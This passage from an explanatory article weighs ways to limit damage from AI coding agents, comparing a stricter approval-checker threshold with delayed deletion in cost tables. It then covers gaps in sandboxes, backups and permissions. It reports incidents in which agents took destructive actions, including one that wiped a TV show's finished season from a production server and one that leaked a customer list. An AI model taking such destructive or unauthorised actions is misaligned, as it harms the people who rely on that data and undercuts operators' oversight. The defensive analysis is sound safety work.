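The expected loss from missed actions is the number of dangerous actions times the miss rate times the average damage. Halving either the miss rate or the average damage therefore halves the expected loss, and the better choice depends on the drawbacks of each.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a miss does $100,000 of damage, and a false alarm costs $2. For every million actions, using only the cautious first stage of Claude Code's checker instead of the full checker would cut misses from 17 to 6.6 and add about 81,000 false alarms. If delayed deletion instead let the operator reverse 95% of misses for $2,000 each, the average damage per miss would fall to $6,900.

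| Change | Misses per million actions | Loss from misses | Cost of extra false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | $1,700,000 | $0 | $1,700,000 |
| Stricter setting | 6.6 | $660,000 | $162,000 | $822,000 |
| Delayed deletion | 17 | $117,000 | $0 | $117,000 |
| Both | 6.6 | $46,000 | $162,000 | $208,000 |

In this example, delayed deletion saves far more than the stricter setting, before counting build and storage costs. Once delayed deletion is in place, the stricter setting is no longer worth its false alarms, so the advice to leave the threshold alone is correct here. But if the checker denies actions automatically and a false alarm costs only 20 cents, the extra false alarms cost about $16,000 and the extra catches still prevent about $72,000 of damage, so the operator should use both delayed deletion and the stricter setting.

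An operator who sets a low threshold because deletions are permanent should raise it again after adding a 48-hour delay before deletions take effect. Otherwise, users will keep answering prompts about damage that the delay already prevents.

### What these limits can't prevent

A sandbox limits damage only if its settings are correct. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes this point about tools that automatically approve every action inside a sandbox. If somebody adds a folder of customer records to the sandbox for one task and forgets to remove it, the agent can damage those records without triggering an approval prompt.

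Backups need the same upkeep. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. According to the report, the deletion erased months of work and the show couldn't air, which suggests that nobody had a usable copy. An operator can confirm that a backup works only by restoring from it, preferably before an agent deletes anything. Even a good backup doesn't prevent all damage, as PocketOS's 30-hour outage shows.

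Agents also need access to do useful work. Of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example, 720 had to leave the sandbox. Many were probably routine, such as web requests, but an agent that deploys software needs permission to change the live system, and one that handles a company's email needs permission to send it. Narrow permissions can limit which system or mailbox the agent reaches, but they can't separate a good deployment or email from a bad one, so a detector or a person still has to check them.

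Delay and backups don't help once data has leaked, as with the customer list emailed to the wrong address. The operator can replace a leaked password, but has to prevent most other leaks by keeping the data away from the agent or by stopping the message before it leaves.
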